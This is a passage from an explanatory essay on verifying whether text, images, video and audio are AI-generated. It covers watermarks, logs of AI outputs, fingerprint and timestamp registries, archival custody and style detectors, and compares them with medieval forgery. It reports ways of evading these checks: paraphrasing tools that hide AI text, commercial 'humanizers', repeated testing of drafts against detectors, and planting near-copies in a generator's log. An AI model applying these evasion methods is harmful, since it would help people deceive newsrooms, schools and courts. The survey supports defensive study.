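These laws work mainly through the company that supplies the tool. The EU's marking requirement also covers developers who give their systems away, so they have to build marking into models they release for download, but they cannot make anyone keep it. Stable Diffusion XL comes with a watermark, which Nemecek and colleagues turned off so that it would not interfere with their experiment. Some researchers train the mark into the model itself, which leaves no separate step to turn off, but copies of older models remain in circulation.

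The EU's AI Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from its labelling duties. China forbids people to maliciously remove or forge labels, but the authorities first have to identify who did it. From January 2027, California will prohibit websites that offer AI models for download from knowingly supplying ones that lack the required marking. This should make models that don't add marks harder to find, though sites outside California's jurisdiction could still offer them.

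Innocent III's order to hand over forged papal letters had a similar limit. He could threaten a clerk whose name he knew, but a forger nobody suspected had no reason to obey.

### What watermarks are good for

The case for watermarks is that they add little time or expense and reach a great many files. Anthropic reports that watermarking has a negligible effect on Claude's speed and none on its price, and Google aims to add only a few per cent to the time it takes to make a picture. A watermark can also survive a screenshot or an upload that strips a credential. A newspaper that receives a picture from a reader can check it in seconds, and if the reader made it with a popular tool and no intent to deceive, the mark will probably still be there. People who have forgotten where a picture came from can check it the same way.

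The main danger is that people will learn to trust anything without a mark. If most AI pictures are labelled, an unlabelled fake may look more convincing than it would if none were. Fábrega and colleagues argue that no technical tool will be enough, and suggest teaching people that a video does not prove the events it appears to show.

Susser and colleagues would instead use watermarks to measure how much AI content there is in a whole collection, such as a music streaming service or a server for scientific papers. They compare this with testing wastewater to follow a disease through a town without testing each resident. Errors matter less here because the service can estimate their number and subtract it. If a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent flags 5,000 of 100,000 songs, about 100 of those are probably mistakes, which leaves roughly 4,900 marked songs. The true number of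 AI songs will be higher, since the count leaves out songs made with tools that don't add watermarks, but a rise from one year to the next could still show that AI music was spreading.

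## Can a registry of media do what a chancery register did?

A registry of media can do what a chancery register did if one organisation records everything it produces. An AI company can then check whether its model wrote a text, and a newspaper can check whether it published an article. But no registry covers enough of the world's pictures, recordings or writing for a missing entry to count against a file from an unknown source.

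A registry stores its evidence separately from the file, so a forger who strips a credential or removes a watermark leaves the registry intact. Engineers and archivists have built or proposed four kinds of registry. An AI company can log its own outputs. A fingerprint database can match a picture to the content credential that was stripped from it. A public timestamp log shows that a file existed by a certain date. An archive can record material from before convincing fakes were easy to make.

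### An AI company's log of its own outputs

The idea of checking suspect text against a company's log dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release. Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built a program called DIPPER that rewrites whole paragraphs, and found that one pass through it hid AI text from most detectors. They proposed that a company should store everything its model writes and let people submit suspect passages. Software would turn each stored text and the suspect one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compute:

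score = max over i of (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

Here y′ is the suspect text and yᵢ is the *i*-th text in the log. An exact copy scores 1, and a reworded one scores a little less. The company treats any text that scores above a chosen threshold as its own model's work. In the tests, BM25, an older search formula that looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight, did better than comparing meanings.

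With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of human-written texts, a log of 3,000 outputs detected 97.8 per cent of the most heavily reworded passages from the model GPT2-XL, while a watermark detected 55.8 per cent. For GPT-3.5, the log detected 96.2 per cent and the best rival method 38.1 per cent.

A real log would be far larger, and the larger it grows, the more human texts will resemble something in it by chance. When Krishna and colleagues increased a log from one million to 15 million outputs, detection of reworded text fell from 98.3 to 97.3 per cent for passages modelled on old books, but from 90.0 to 80.4 per cent for passages modelled on Wikipedia. The method needed passages of about 50 tokens to work well, and at 20 tokens it found fewer than a quarter of the reworded texts. The false alarm rate is also high for a serious accusation, since a university that checked 10,000 essays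 its students had written themselves would wrongly flag about 100.

Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would need only five terabytes a month to store its output, about the capacity of one portable hard disk. Privacy was a harder problem, because even a yes-or-no reply reveals something about what other people have asked a chatbot to write. The method also doesn't work for models that people run on their own computers, since no company sees the output.

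*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey from later that year, notes that only a model's owner can run such a check. It suggests that matching text against a log might be the most accurate method where the law permits it, and that parties to a lawsuit might ask a company for access.

Companies have since used logs mainly for their own investigations. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes internal search tools that could trace a video or its sound to the company's Sora generator "with high accuracy", but gives no figures. OpenAI withdrew Sora a month later. OpenAI's public checking tool looks for credentials and watermarks instead of searching a log.

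Few rules require providers to keep logs. According to IPTC (2026), the EU's code of practice makes fingerprinting or logging an optional addition to signed metadata and watermarks. Young and colleagues report that Chinese rules on synthetic media do require providers to store log information.

*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) proposes a registry that the public could search without seeing its contents. AI companies would send encrypted fingerprints of their images to a private database. Anyone could then submit a picture's encrypted fingerprint and learn only whether the database holds a similar one. The fingerprints are encrypted because someone might use a leaked one to reconstruct part of the request that produced the picture, including personal details.

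### Matching a stripped picture to its credential

Unlike the hash in a content credential, a fingerprint stays nearly the same when someone compresses or resizes a picture. Meta's PDQ, for example, reduces a picture to a 64-by-64 grid of brightness values, measures the broad patterns of light and dark, and turns them into 256 ones and zeros. If a registry stores this code next to the picture's credential, software can compute the code for a copy that has lost its credential, find the closest entry and retrieve the credential.

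In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (October 2026), Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni tested this on a registry of 98,985 pictures from a product catalogue. They searched it with altered copies, and set each method to wrongly match two unrelated pictures about once in ten million comparisons.

| Fingerprint | Altered copies matched to the right original | Open to commercial use |
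|---|---|---|
| Winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest | 75.5% | No |
| SSCD | 71.2% | No |
| DINOv2, larger version | 65.0% | Yes |
| PDQ | 49.5% | Yes |
| ISCC, 64-bit version | 42.7% | Yes |

The averages don't show how much the results differed by kind of alteration. Every method handled compression and resizing well. PDQ found none of the pictures that the researchers had cropped to 70 per cent of their width and height, or rotated by 15 degrees, whereas a smaller version of DINOv2 found 91 per cent of the cropped ones. Every method missed most of the pictures that filled only part of a screenshot. The best method found 18 per cent, the best one open to commercial use found 4 per cent, and PDQ and the other simple codes found none. This is a serious weakness because pictures commonly lose their credentials through screenshots.

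Most of the false matches came from near-copies, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones or the same ring with a different stone. The methods rarely confused two different photographs of one product. The researchers normally grouped the near-copies together. When they counted them as separate items, they had to set the matching threshold so strictly that no method found more than about 24 per cent of the altered copies. A news archive would have the same difficulty with photographs taken a second apart.

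The risk of a false match also grows with the registry. If it contains N pictures and the chance of a false match in one comparison is *p*, a search will produce N*p* false matches on average:

| Pictures in the registry | False matches per search, if *p* is one in ten million |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 million | 1 |
| 1 billion | 100 |

A registry of ten million pictures would need a *p* of about one in a billion to keep false matches below one search in a hundred. The test was too small to measure error rates that low. A false match is worse than a failed search, because it assigns a picture the history of a different one.

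Young and colleagues therefore class a fingerprint match as weak evidence and recommend that a person compare the pictures. The registry then has to keep at least a small copy of every picture, which costs much more than storing codes. The researchers still see a use for fingerprints in forensic work, and companies already use them to find known images of child abuse and copyrighted videos.

Fingerprints can expose private material too. Researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from PDQ fingerprints, and C2PA's format puts the fingerprint in the credential, where anyone can read it. If the owner deletes a picture but its credential stays online, a stranger may be able to recover a rough version.

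No single office runs these registries. In September 2026, C2PA's list of approved methods for recovering credentials contained 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints. ISCC was the only fingerprint on the list that was an open standard for several kinds of media. Most of the others were companies' own services. Someone with a picture stripped of its credentials may therefore have to ask several companies, much as a medieval litigant might have had to search several archives. Young and colleagues leave open whether the stores of credentials should be merged or linked.

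A registry can also combine fingerprints with watermarks. Together they recovered 69 per cent of the altered images in one test by Kazempourradi and colleagues. But adding a watermark changed the ISCC code of 62 per cent of images too much for it to still match, so a company should compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

### Public timestamp logs

A forger with blank parchment could date a charter to 1065. A public timestamp log makes such backdating very difficult because nobody can add a file under a past date.

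*Authenticated Attributes* (2024), from Starling Lab, a research centre at Stanford, compares the method to the numbered plastic seal on a lorry. The sender tells the receiver the number separately, so a thief who replaces the seal cannot also change the record of its number. For a picture, the number is its hash, and the record must be kept where the picture's owner cannot change it.

One service printed its hashes in the *New York Times*. Newer services such as OpenTimestamps use blockchains, which are shared records that many computers hold copies of. Neither has to publish a hash for every file. Suppose four people submit files *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The service computes the hash of each, combines them in pairs and hashes the results again:

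top = H( H( H(*a*), H(*b*) ), H( H(*c*), H(*d*) ) )

Only the top hash goes into the newspaper. To show that *a* was in the batch, its owner needs the file, the hash of *b* and the combined hash of *c* and *d*. Anyone can then recompute the top hash and compare it with the printed one. For a batch of a million files, the owner would need only about twenty other hashes.

A match proves that the file existed when the newspaper went to press. It does not show whether the picture is genuine, or when someone made the file, since people can submit old pictures. The log produces practically no false matches, but it misses every copy that differs by a single pixel, so the owner has to keep the exact file.

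Starling Lab argues that people should usually believe the older of two versions of an image, because tampered images "don't go back in time". Its example is a clip from *The Shining* (1980) in which software later replaced Jack Nicholson's face with Jim Carrey's. Reuters used similar reasoning to show that a photograph supposedly of Dutch farmers protesting in 2022 came from 2019.

This works when the original was widely seen. Otherwise, the oldest copy in the log may not be the oldest copy that exists. If a photographer never submits a picture, a forger can alter it and submit the altered version. The argument also doesn't help with a scene that AI invented, because there is no earlier version to find.

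Privacy is less of a problem here, because the log contains only hashes and nobody can reconstruct a photograph from its hash. Short texts are less safe, because if a form differs from others only in the name on it, someone can hash the form with every likely name and check which hash is in the log.

Starling Lab's own tool adds statements from people who have examined a picture. Each author signs a statement that identifies the picture by its hash. If someone reports that Reuters considers a photograph false, a reader can check whether Reuters signed that claim. The reader still decides whom to believe, as a judge did with witnesses, but can be sure who made the statement and which file it was about.

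### Records of older material

In the *New York Times* article *AI is Coming for the Past, too*, Shapiro and Mattmann (2024) worried that once people learned to distrust anything without a watermark, everything older would be open to doubt. Forgers could invent compromising photographs of historical figures, alter stories in old newspapers or change names on title deeds. AI companies had already gathered a large share of the world's digitised documents to train their models, so Shapiro and Mattmann proposed that these companies record watermarked and time-stamped versions of them, including newspaper archives. Anyone with a suspect document could then compare its hash with the recorded one.

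They expected cost and copyright to be the main obstacles, since copyright had limited Google's effort to put millions of library books online. But a record made for checking need not be public, which avoids many of the copyright objections. They thought governments and companies should both be willing to pay. AI companies would benefit directly, because models trained on AI-generated text get worse, and a record of older material would help the companies separate human writing from AI-generated text.

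The article does not say how the comparison would handle copies. Two scans of the same unaltered newspaper page have different hashes. A fingerprint would match both scans, but it would probably also match a scan of a deed to a copy in which someone had changed one name. Young and colleagues warn that a small edit can change the meaning without changing the fingerprint. A useful record would therefore need the full text or image, so that a person or a program could compare it with the copy word by word.

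Such a record would expose changes to documents that scholars already know, but it would be much less useful against a forgery presented as a new discovery. Shapiro and Mattmann mention the Zinoviev Letter, purportedly a secret message from the head of the Communist International in Moscow to the British Communist Party, which the *Daily Mail* published four days before the British general election of 1924. A later official inquiry concluded that it was most likely the work of Russian émigrés. An archive of published documents would not have contained the letter even if it were genuine, so its absence would have proved nothing. The only relevant register was in Moscow, and British voters had little reason to trust what officials there said it contained.

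### When a missing entry means something

As with medieval registers, a missing entry is strong evidence only if the registry is nearly complete.

Suppose someone publishes an image of a shocking reply and says that a company's chatbot wrote it. If the log holds 99 per cent of the chatbot's replies, a failed search makes the odds that the reply was invented 100 times higher. The company is then in the position of Innocent III, who knew that he had not approved the Milan letter. However, users may ask a company to delete their conversations, and this privacy protection weakens the evidence from a failed search because each deletion makes the log less complete.

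The same log is less decisive about a text of unknown origin. A search that found no match lowered the odds that the company's model had written the text by a factor of about 37 for the book-like passages, but only 5 for the Wikipedia-like ones. Either way, another company's model could still have written it.

| Registry | Is a missing entry strong evidence? |
|---|---|
| AI company's log | Yes, against a claim that its model produced an exact text or file |
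| Newsroom's record of its own publications | Yes, against a supposed article or broadcast, if the record includes withdrawn and regional versions |
| Complete run of a digitised newspaper | Yes, against a supposed article in one of its issues |
| Fingerprint database of signed pictures | No, because few people sign their pictures and many altered copies go unmatched |
| Public timestamp log | No, because people submit very few files |
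| Collections of letters and private papers | No, because most such documents never reach an archive |

A newsroom's own record may be the most practical of these. Fakes often copy a well-known newspaper's name and layout, and the newspaper can search its own system in minutes, without new technology, to check whether it published the item. It would still have to publish the result and keep the old versions of web pages that its staff change.

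### Custody instead of a mark

Archivists have long relied on a record's chain of custody, which doesn't depend on a mark on the document. It is the history of where the record has been, who has had it, and what each of them did to it.

The archivist Luciana Duranti brought diplomatics into this work with *Diplomatics: New Uses for an Old Science* (1989), which argued that methods developed for medieval charters also suited modern records, including those on magnetic tape and disc. An archivist should ask who created a record, in the course of what activity and under what rules. The answers can determine which version of a computer file is the original. If the file was complete and had legal force, a printout is a copy, but if only the paper version had legal force, the file was a final draft.

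Duranti separated three kinds of authenticity:

- **Legal:** a public authority has guaranteed the document.
- **Diplomatic:** the document follows the practice of its stated time and place, and the proper person signed it.
- **Historical:** what the document states is true.

A document can be legally, diplomatically or historically authentic without being all three. An official certificate with the wrong date of birth is legally and diplomatically authentic but historically false. A forged charter for a right that the monks really held was historically true but neither legally nor diplomatically authentic.

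Duranti later led InterPARES, an international research project on electronic records that began in 1999 at the University of British Columbia. The project treated a record as authentic if archivists could establish its identity and show that nobody had improperly changed it. Its requirements for archives included unbroken custody, controls on who could alter records, and documentation of every copy. It concluded that digital signatures were suited to sending records but could not by themselves keep them authentic over time.

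Archives have to convert the files they preserve because software stops being able to open old formats. A converted photograph may look identical, but its hash no longer matches and its credential fails. A custody record can link the two versions by listing who converted the file, when and with what program, along with the hashes before and after. Since the early 2000s many archives have used a standard called PREMIS to record such changes.

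Encoding the Past's *Preserving Trust in AI Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026), a talk to librarians and archivists, says a later phase of InterPARES produced many case studies on how AI affects authenticity. It also warns that detailed records of how staff used AI on a collection may reveal things that donors or communities wanted to keep private.

Custody is harder to check than a signature, because anyone with the right software can test a signature in seconds but has to trust an archive's staff and procedures. An archive also cannot vouch for what happened to a file before it arrived, so the chain of custody is strongest when the archive receives records soon after their creation, from an office that made them in its ordinary work.

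### False entries

Relying on an archive to authenticate documents has long been vulnerable to forgers. Duranti explains that in the ancient world a document became authentic by being kept in a designated place, such as a temple or a treasury. Forgers responded by depositing forgeries there. By the sixth century, Justinian's law code had introduced rules for examining the documents themselves.

Modern registries can take in false material just as easily. A company may add credentials to its old files years later, and Young and colleagues note that the added information may be false. The signature and signing date would still be genuine, just as Innocent III's confirmation of the forged Evesham bulls was genuine.

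An AI company's log has its own weakness, because users decide what the model produces. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can give it to an image generator and ask for a close copy. Young and colleagues describe this as a way to mislead detectors, but it would also put a near-duplicate in the generator's log. A search for the real photograph would then find a match, making the photograph look artificial. This is even easier with text, since a user can ask a chatbot to repeat a passage word for word.

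An earlier record is the best defence. If the photographer had put the picture's hash in a public timestamp log, anyone could see that the picture existed before the generator's version. Young and colleagues suggest a similar record, a shared store where photographers could keep their signed credentials with the date. The photographer would need to have made either record before the dispute began.

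Whoever controls a registry can also remove entries. Shapiro and Mattmann recall that in 1992 newly independent Slovenia erased more than 18,000 people from its register of residents, most of them Roma or members of other minorities. In many cases officials also destroyed the paper records, and people lost homes and pensions. Public hashes of those records could have revealed that something had been deleted, but recovering the contents would have required a surviving copy.

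## Can software recognise AI content by its style?

Software can recognise a large share of AI-written text by its style if the detector's makers had text from the same model or a similar one. It is less reliable when someone has used a new model to rewrite a human draft. Most specialised detectors do little better than guessing on pictures, video and speech of the kind that circulates online.

People use detectors anyway because a detector needs only the file, while credentials, watermarks and registry entries have to be created in advance.

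### How detectors work

The simplest text detectors measure how predictable the wording is. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes one that runs the text through a language model and computes its average log-likelihood:

L = (1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gives each token, given the ones before it. Language models tend to pick probable words, so AI text usually scores higher than human text. If the model gave every token in one text a probability of 0.4 and every token in another 0.1, the texts would score −0.92 and −2.30, and the first would be more likely to come from a machine. A refinement called Binoculars compares the results of two related models to keep an unusual subject from making AI text look human.

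Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero are neural networks that learn from examples. Pangram's makers train it on human texts and on AI texts that closely match them, so it learns differences in style instead of subject. General-purpose AI models can now do the same job without special training when asked whether a human or an AI wrote a text.

Many image detectors also learn from examples, while others look for traces of a particular step in generation. Many generators build a picture in compressed form and use a program called an autoencoder to turn it into pixels. Running a picture through the same autoencoder usually leaves a generated one almost unchanged, while a photograph loses more detail. Speech detectors look for similar traces in the fine structure of the sound.

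Forensic examiners also use physical evidence. A camera's sensor has slightly uneven pixels that leave the same faint pattern in every picture the camera takes, so an examiner with other pictures from that camera can test whether a disputed one came from it. Shadows and reflections should fit the position of the light.

### Text from old and new models

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on more than 36,000 documents from 24 public collections, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 per cent of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. The models could have seen some of these collections in training, but results were nearly as good on stories that appeared later.

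Texts that mixed human and AI work were harder to recognise. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 96.5 per cent of the fully AI texts, compared with 81.2 per cent of those in which AI had written up or polished a person's ideas. Some of these misses are understandable, since the lightest edits changed only about 2 per cent of the words.

For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) took 4,000 abstracts that a scientific journal had published before ChatGPT existed and had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each one. They then trained detectors on different sets of rewrites and set each detector to flag 1 per cent of human-written abstracts.

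| Rewrites the detector learned from | Share of rewrites it caught |
|---|---|
| The version it was judging | 99.9% (median) |
| That version and the company's earlier ones | 99.3% (median) |
| The company's earlier versions only | At least 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer |
| GPT-4 only | At most 0.6% for any OpenAI version from GPT-5 on |

Detectors worked on most new model versions but failed suddenly on two, rather than getting steadily worse with each release. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions also failed on an older one, catching almost none of GPT-4's rewrites.

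Vocabulary explains much of this pattern. Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each pair of versions used each word:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p and q are a word's frequencies in the two versions, m is their average, and the sums run over all words. The result is 0 if the two versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. The larger the result, the worse a detector trained on one version generally did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their companies' earlier models. An institution could run this comparison on a sample of text from each new model to see whether its detector needs retraining.

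Training on every version did not solve the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways to cover all 23 versions, and also tested Pangram 3.3.2, the release on sale at the time.

| Screen | Human abstracts wrongly flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors side by side, any of which can flag a text | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| One detector trained on all 23 versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |
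| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0.02% (1 of 5,000) | 79.8% |

Pangram's miss rate varied widely between models and was lowest for GPT-5, at 6.5 per cent. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) says Pangram advertises 99.98 per cent accuracy on AI-generated text and almost no false alarms. The test supports the claim about false alarms. The accuracy claim is about AI-generated text, but many buyers would expect it to also cover a human abstract that AI has rewritten in full.

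Newer versions of Pangram also miss some AI writing. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on mathematical writing by GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Pangram labelled at most a quarter of the passages as AI or mixed. It labelled only 10.8 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's proofs this way, probably because proofs leave a writer few choices of wording. The researchers' own detector caught 27.4 per cent of these proofs, and 64.5 per cent after they retrained it on a small amount of text from the new models.

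### Pictures, video and speech from the internet

In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI pictures caught and the share of photographs accepted. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Detectors | AI pictures caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
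|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialised image detectors (average) | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Six AI models adapted for forensic work (average) | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| Eight general-purpose AI models (average) | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of all 24 | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

One specialised detector averaged 95 per cent on eight older collections and 61 per cent on this one. Some older collections are probably too easy. *Déjà VAE* (2026) found that scores on one widely used collection overstate how well detectors do on pictures from the internet. The researchers also warned the makers of the Chameleon collection about a shortcut in the files' metadata. Yu and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

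Small edits were the hardest to catch. A Chinese newspaper reported that someone had edited two parked vehicles out of a photograph and submitted it as proof of clearing a fire hazard. None of the 24 detectors both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. For 17 of 20 such pairs of original and edited pictures, most detectors accepted both.

The general-purpose models did better partly because they could use general knowledge. Kimi K3 classified a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake because the sign had survived the wildfire, an argument much like Lorenzo Valla's about Constantinople. These models also relied on clues around the picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped out captions, logos and other surrounding material, the share of fakes the models detected fell by 12.8 percentage points.

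Video detectors did worse. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested them using 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and similar events. Nine generators continued the scene from the first frame of each clip, and the researchers measured how often a detector gave a fake clip a higher "fake" score than the real one. Seven specialised detectors had done this 68 to 99 per cent of the time on earlier collections, but on the new clips they averaged between 44 and 57 per cent, depending on the generator.

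A newer detector, Skyra, had apparently learned to use a clip's length as a clue, because a length of exactly five seconds was linked to the right answer in its training data. It caught 96.4 per cent of one generator's clips when they all lasted about five seconds, but only 33.8 per cent when their length varied. When the researchers replaced the times on the frames with plain numbers, its balanced accuracy fell from 68.5 to 54.4 per cent.

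The detectors also missed more fakes after the kinds of changes that happen when videos are shared. Liang and colleagues re-encoded the clips, halved their dimensions, lowered the frame rate and added a news badge, and the share of fakes that Skyra and a similar detector caught fell from 46 to 1.4 per cent. In a separate test on re-encoded clips, adding the badge alone cut the share from 29.9 to 14 per cent, although it changed nothing in the scene.

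*VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight speech detectors on recent voice generators in English and Spanish. It reports each detector's equal error rate, the error rate when the detector is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The best detector's rate was 29 per cent, and four of the eight were at 47 per cent or worse. Saving the clips as MP3 files raised the best detector's rate from 26.7 to 48.4 per cent, but adding white noise lowered it to about 17 per cent.

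Compression can also confuse detectors because some voice generators use the same technology. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested detectors on speech that had passed through neural codecs, programs that compress speech and then rebuild it with a neural network. All the detectors performed much worse on this speech. Those that had learned to treat traces of a codec as a sign of fakery were affected most, since real recordings can carry these traces too.

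### How well people do

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 people without forensic training 20 photographs each, half of them AI-made. The pictures were the kind people submit with small legal claims, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. Participants were right 64.8 per cent of the time, but did no better than chance on pictures from the two best generators. They rejected 51.3 per cent of the genuine receipts.

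Quick answers were more accurate than slow ones. The fastest fifth, which took about 12 seconds, were right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. People probably spent longer on the pictures they were unsure about.

Four AI models made the opposite mistake. They accepted every genuine photograph but caught, on average, only 5.9 per cent of the pictures from the generator that was hardest to detect. Their errors had little in common with people's, so Tan and colleagues recommend combining human and AI judgement with content credentials.

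People had similar trouble with video. Liang and colleagues' 20 reviewers recognised 60.3 per cent of the fakes and mistook 22.8 per cent of the real clips for fakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study in which people mistook GPT-4o for a human 77 per cent of the time after a five-minute text conversation, and another in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time.

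Groups may do better. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May – For Now* (2026) studies a Reddit forum where users examine suspect items together. It cites research in which crowds gave better collective answers when they also saw a machine's verdict.

### How often a flag is right

A detector's flags, like watermark alarms, are less reliable when fakes are rare. If a detector catches a share r of the fakes and wrongly flags a share f of the genuine items, and a share b of all items are fake, then:

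share of flags that are right = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine items, and someone runs it on 100,000 items.

| Share of items that are fake | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |

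Lowering the false alarm rate does far more to make flags reliable than catching the last few fakes. With Pangram's rate of one in 5,000, 98 per cent of flags would be right if only 1 per cent of items were fake. That rate is based on a single false alarm, however, so the true rate could be as high as 0.11 per cent, which would lower the figure to 90 per cent. With the same share of fakes, only about 28 per cent of flags from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best detector in Yu and colleagues' test of pictures, would be right.

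Fakes are common in some settings. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram on submissions to one of its tracks and rejected 178, or 18.4 per cent, without review. If Pangram's false alarm rate was the same for these papers as for abstracts, it probably flagged none of them by mistake.

### Who gets wrongly accused

Detectors that treat unpredictable wording as a sign of human authorship are more likely to raise false alarms about writers with a limited vocabulary. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on English exam essays by Chinese students, in which one detector flagged nearly 98 per cent of the essays as AI-generated. The detectors rarely flagged essays by native speakers. Formal writing such as literature reviews also triggers false alarms.

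Turnitin replied that its detector showed the gap only for texts shorter than 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That study also mentions anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI output. Comparisons between groups of writers can mislead, because the groups may write about different things. *Style as a Confound* (2026) therefore compares scores for the same academic document before and after professional editing.

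Current detectors wrongly flag human writing as AI far less often than those of 2023 did. But a journal had already edited the 5,000 abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, so the results are a poor guide to how often Pangram wrongly flags students writing in a second language.

The false alarm rate also depends on how a school or editor reads the result. GPTZero and Pangram have a "mixed" label as well as "AI" and "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false alarm rate rose about tenfold if the reader also counted mixed and low-confidence results as AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran both detectors on 1,000 articles, and they disagreed on 118. In 108 of those cases, Pangram labelled the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human.

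### Why a royal chancery was easier to recognise

Experts on medieval documents did best when they had many trustworthy specimens, the issuing office had fixed habits, and the forger could not study the same material. Detector makers can get more specimens than Mabillon could, because they can generate as many as they like from any public model. A single model also has a more consistent style than any group of clerks, so a detector trained on the right version rarely fails.

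But there are many models, and their styles do not last. The 23 versions that Nakajima and Mizuno studied came from only three companies, which together released one about every seven weeks. Companies also train models on one another's output, which may blur the differences. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98 per cent of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but no model they tested managed more than 35 per cent for eight other companies. The models usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's.

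The forger's position has changed even more. Thietmar of Merseburg could not ask Otto II's clerks whether the monogram on his draft looked right, but today anyone can submit a draft to a detector, change it and try again. At Pangram's listed price of five cents per 100 words, checking a 750-word text costs about 38 cents. Other companies sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to get past detectors, and some guarantee success.

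The same contest exists in manuscript studies, where published arguments against one forgery help the next forger. Fedeli's *How to prove my Written Artefact is not a forgery?* describes this with the quoted phrase "better sensors, better forgers". With AI the cycle is much shorter, because the forger no longer has to wait for an expert to publish.

### Where the old conditions still hold

Style remains good evidence when the supposed author has left a large body of genuine writing. Desai and colleagues asked AI models to identify the author of a single text, without internet access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of 15,000 unpublished anonymous reviews from a 2020 conference. Across all the kinds of text in the study, it was right 87 per cent of the time when its stated confidence was 25 per cent or more.

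The results depended on how much of the author's work the model had probably seen. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92 per cent of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, and of none of the 91 stories by authors unfamiliar to it. A checker can therefore have the model rate its familiarity with a writer beforehand and disregard its attribution if it reports none, a safeguard Innocent III lacked when he vouched for Pope Constantine's bulls.

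However, the study tested only genuine texts, and recognising an author's real work is easier than telling it from a careful imitation. Recognising authors by their style can also expose reviewers who were promised anonymity.

A slow investigation of one item can succeed where a detector fails. To decide which of their pictures were fake, Yu and colleagues relied on reporters who had found the original photograph, creators who had explained what they did, and fact-checkers' published findings, without using any detector. In 37 per cent of these cases, at least three-quarters of the 24 detectors classified the picture as real. The collection leaves out fakes that nobody traced, so it can't show how often such investigations succeed.

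### Exposing a fake and proving an item genuine

Fedeli takes up the Italian scholar Umberto Eco's argument that experts have strong grounds for identifying forgeries but weaker criteria for proving that something is authentic. One impossible feature is enough to rule out a document's authenticity. For example, radiocarbon dating might show that the parchment came from an animal that died centuries after the document's stated date. A document with no such feature may be genuine or may be a careful forgery.

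Physical tests can fail in the same way. Stanford University has a forged leaf of the Qur'an written on old parchment, so dating the skin would not have exposed it. Scholars recognised the forgery from its badly formed letters and implausibly placed vowel dots, and because one expert could identify where the parchment came from.

Genuine items can also fall under suspicion. In 1895 the scholar Agnes Smith-Lewis acquired a palimpsest, a manuscript whose first text someone had removed to reuse the parchment. Alphonse Mingana, who lived in Birmingham, edited it with her in 1914. Doubters later linked the manuscript to him and pointed out that an industrial city such as Birmingham had the means to make fakes. Studying the writing did not settle whether the manuscript was genuine, but Fedeli did so in 2011 by showing that it came from Saint Catherine's monastery in Sinai.

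A detector's "human" label is weak evidence because it means only that the software found no signs of AI that it could recognise. Pangram gave that label to four-fifths of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

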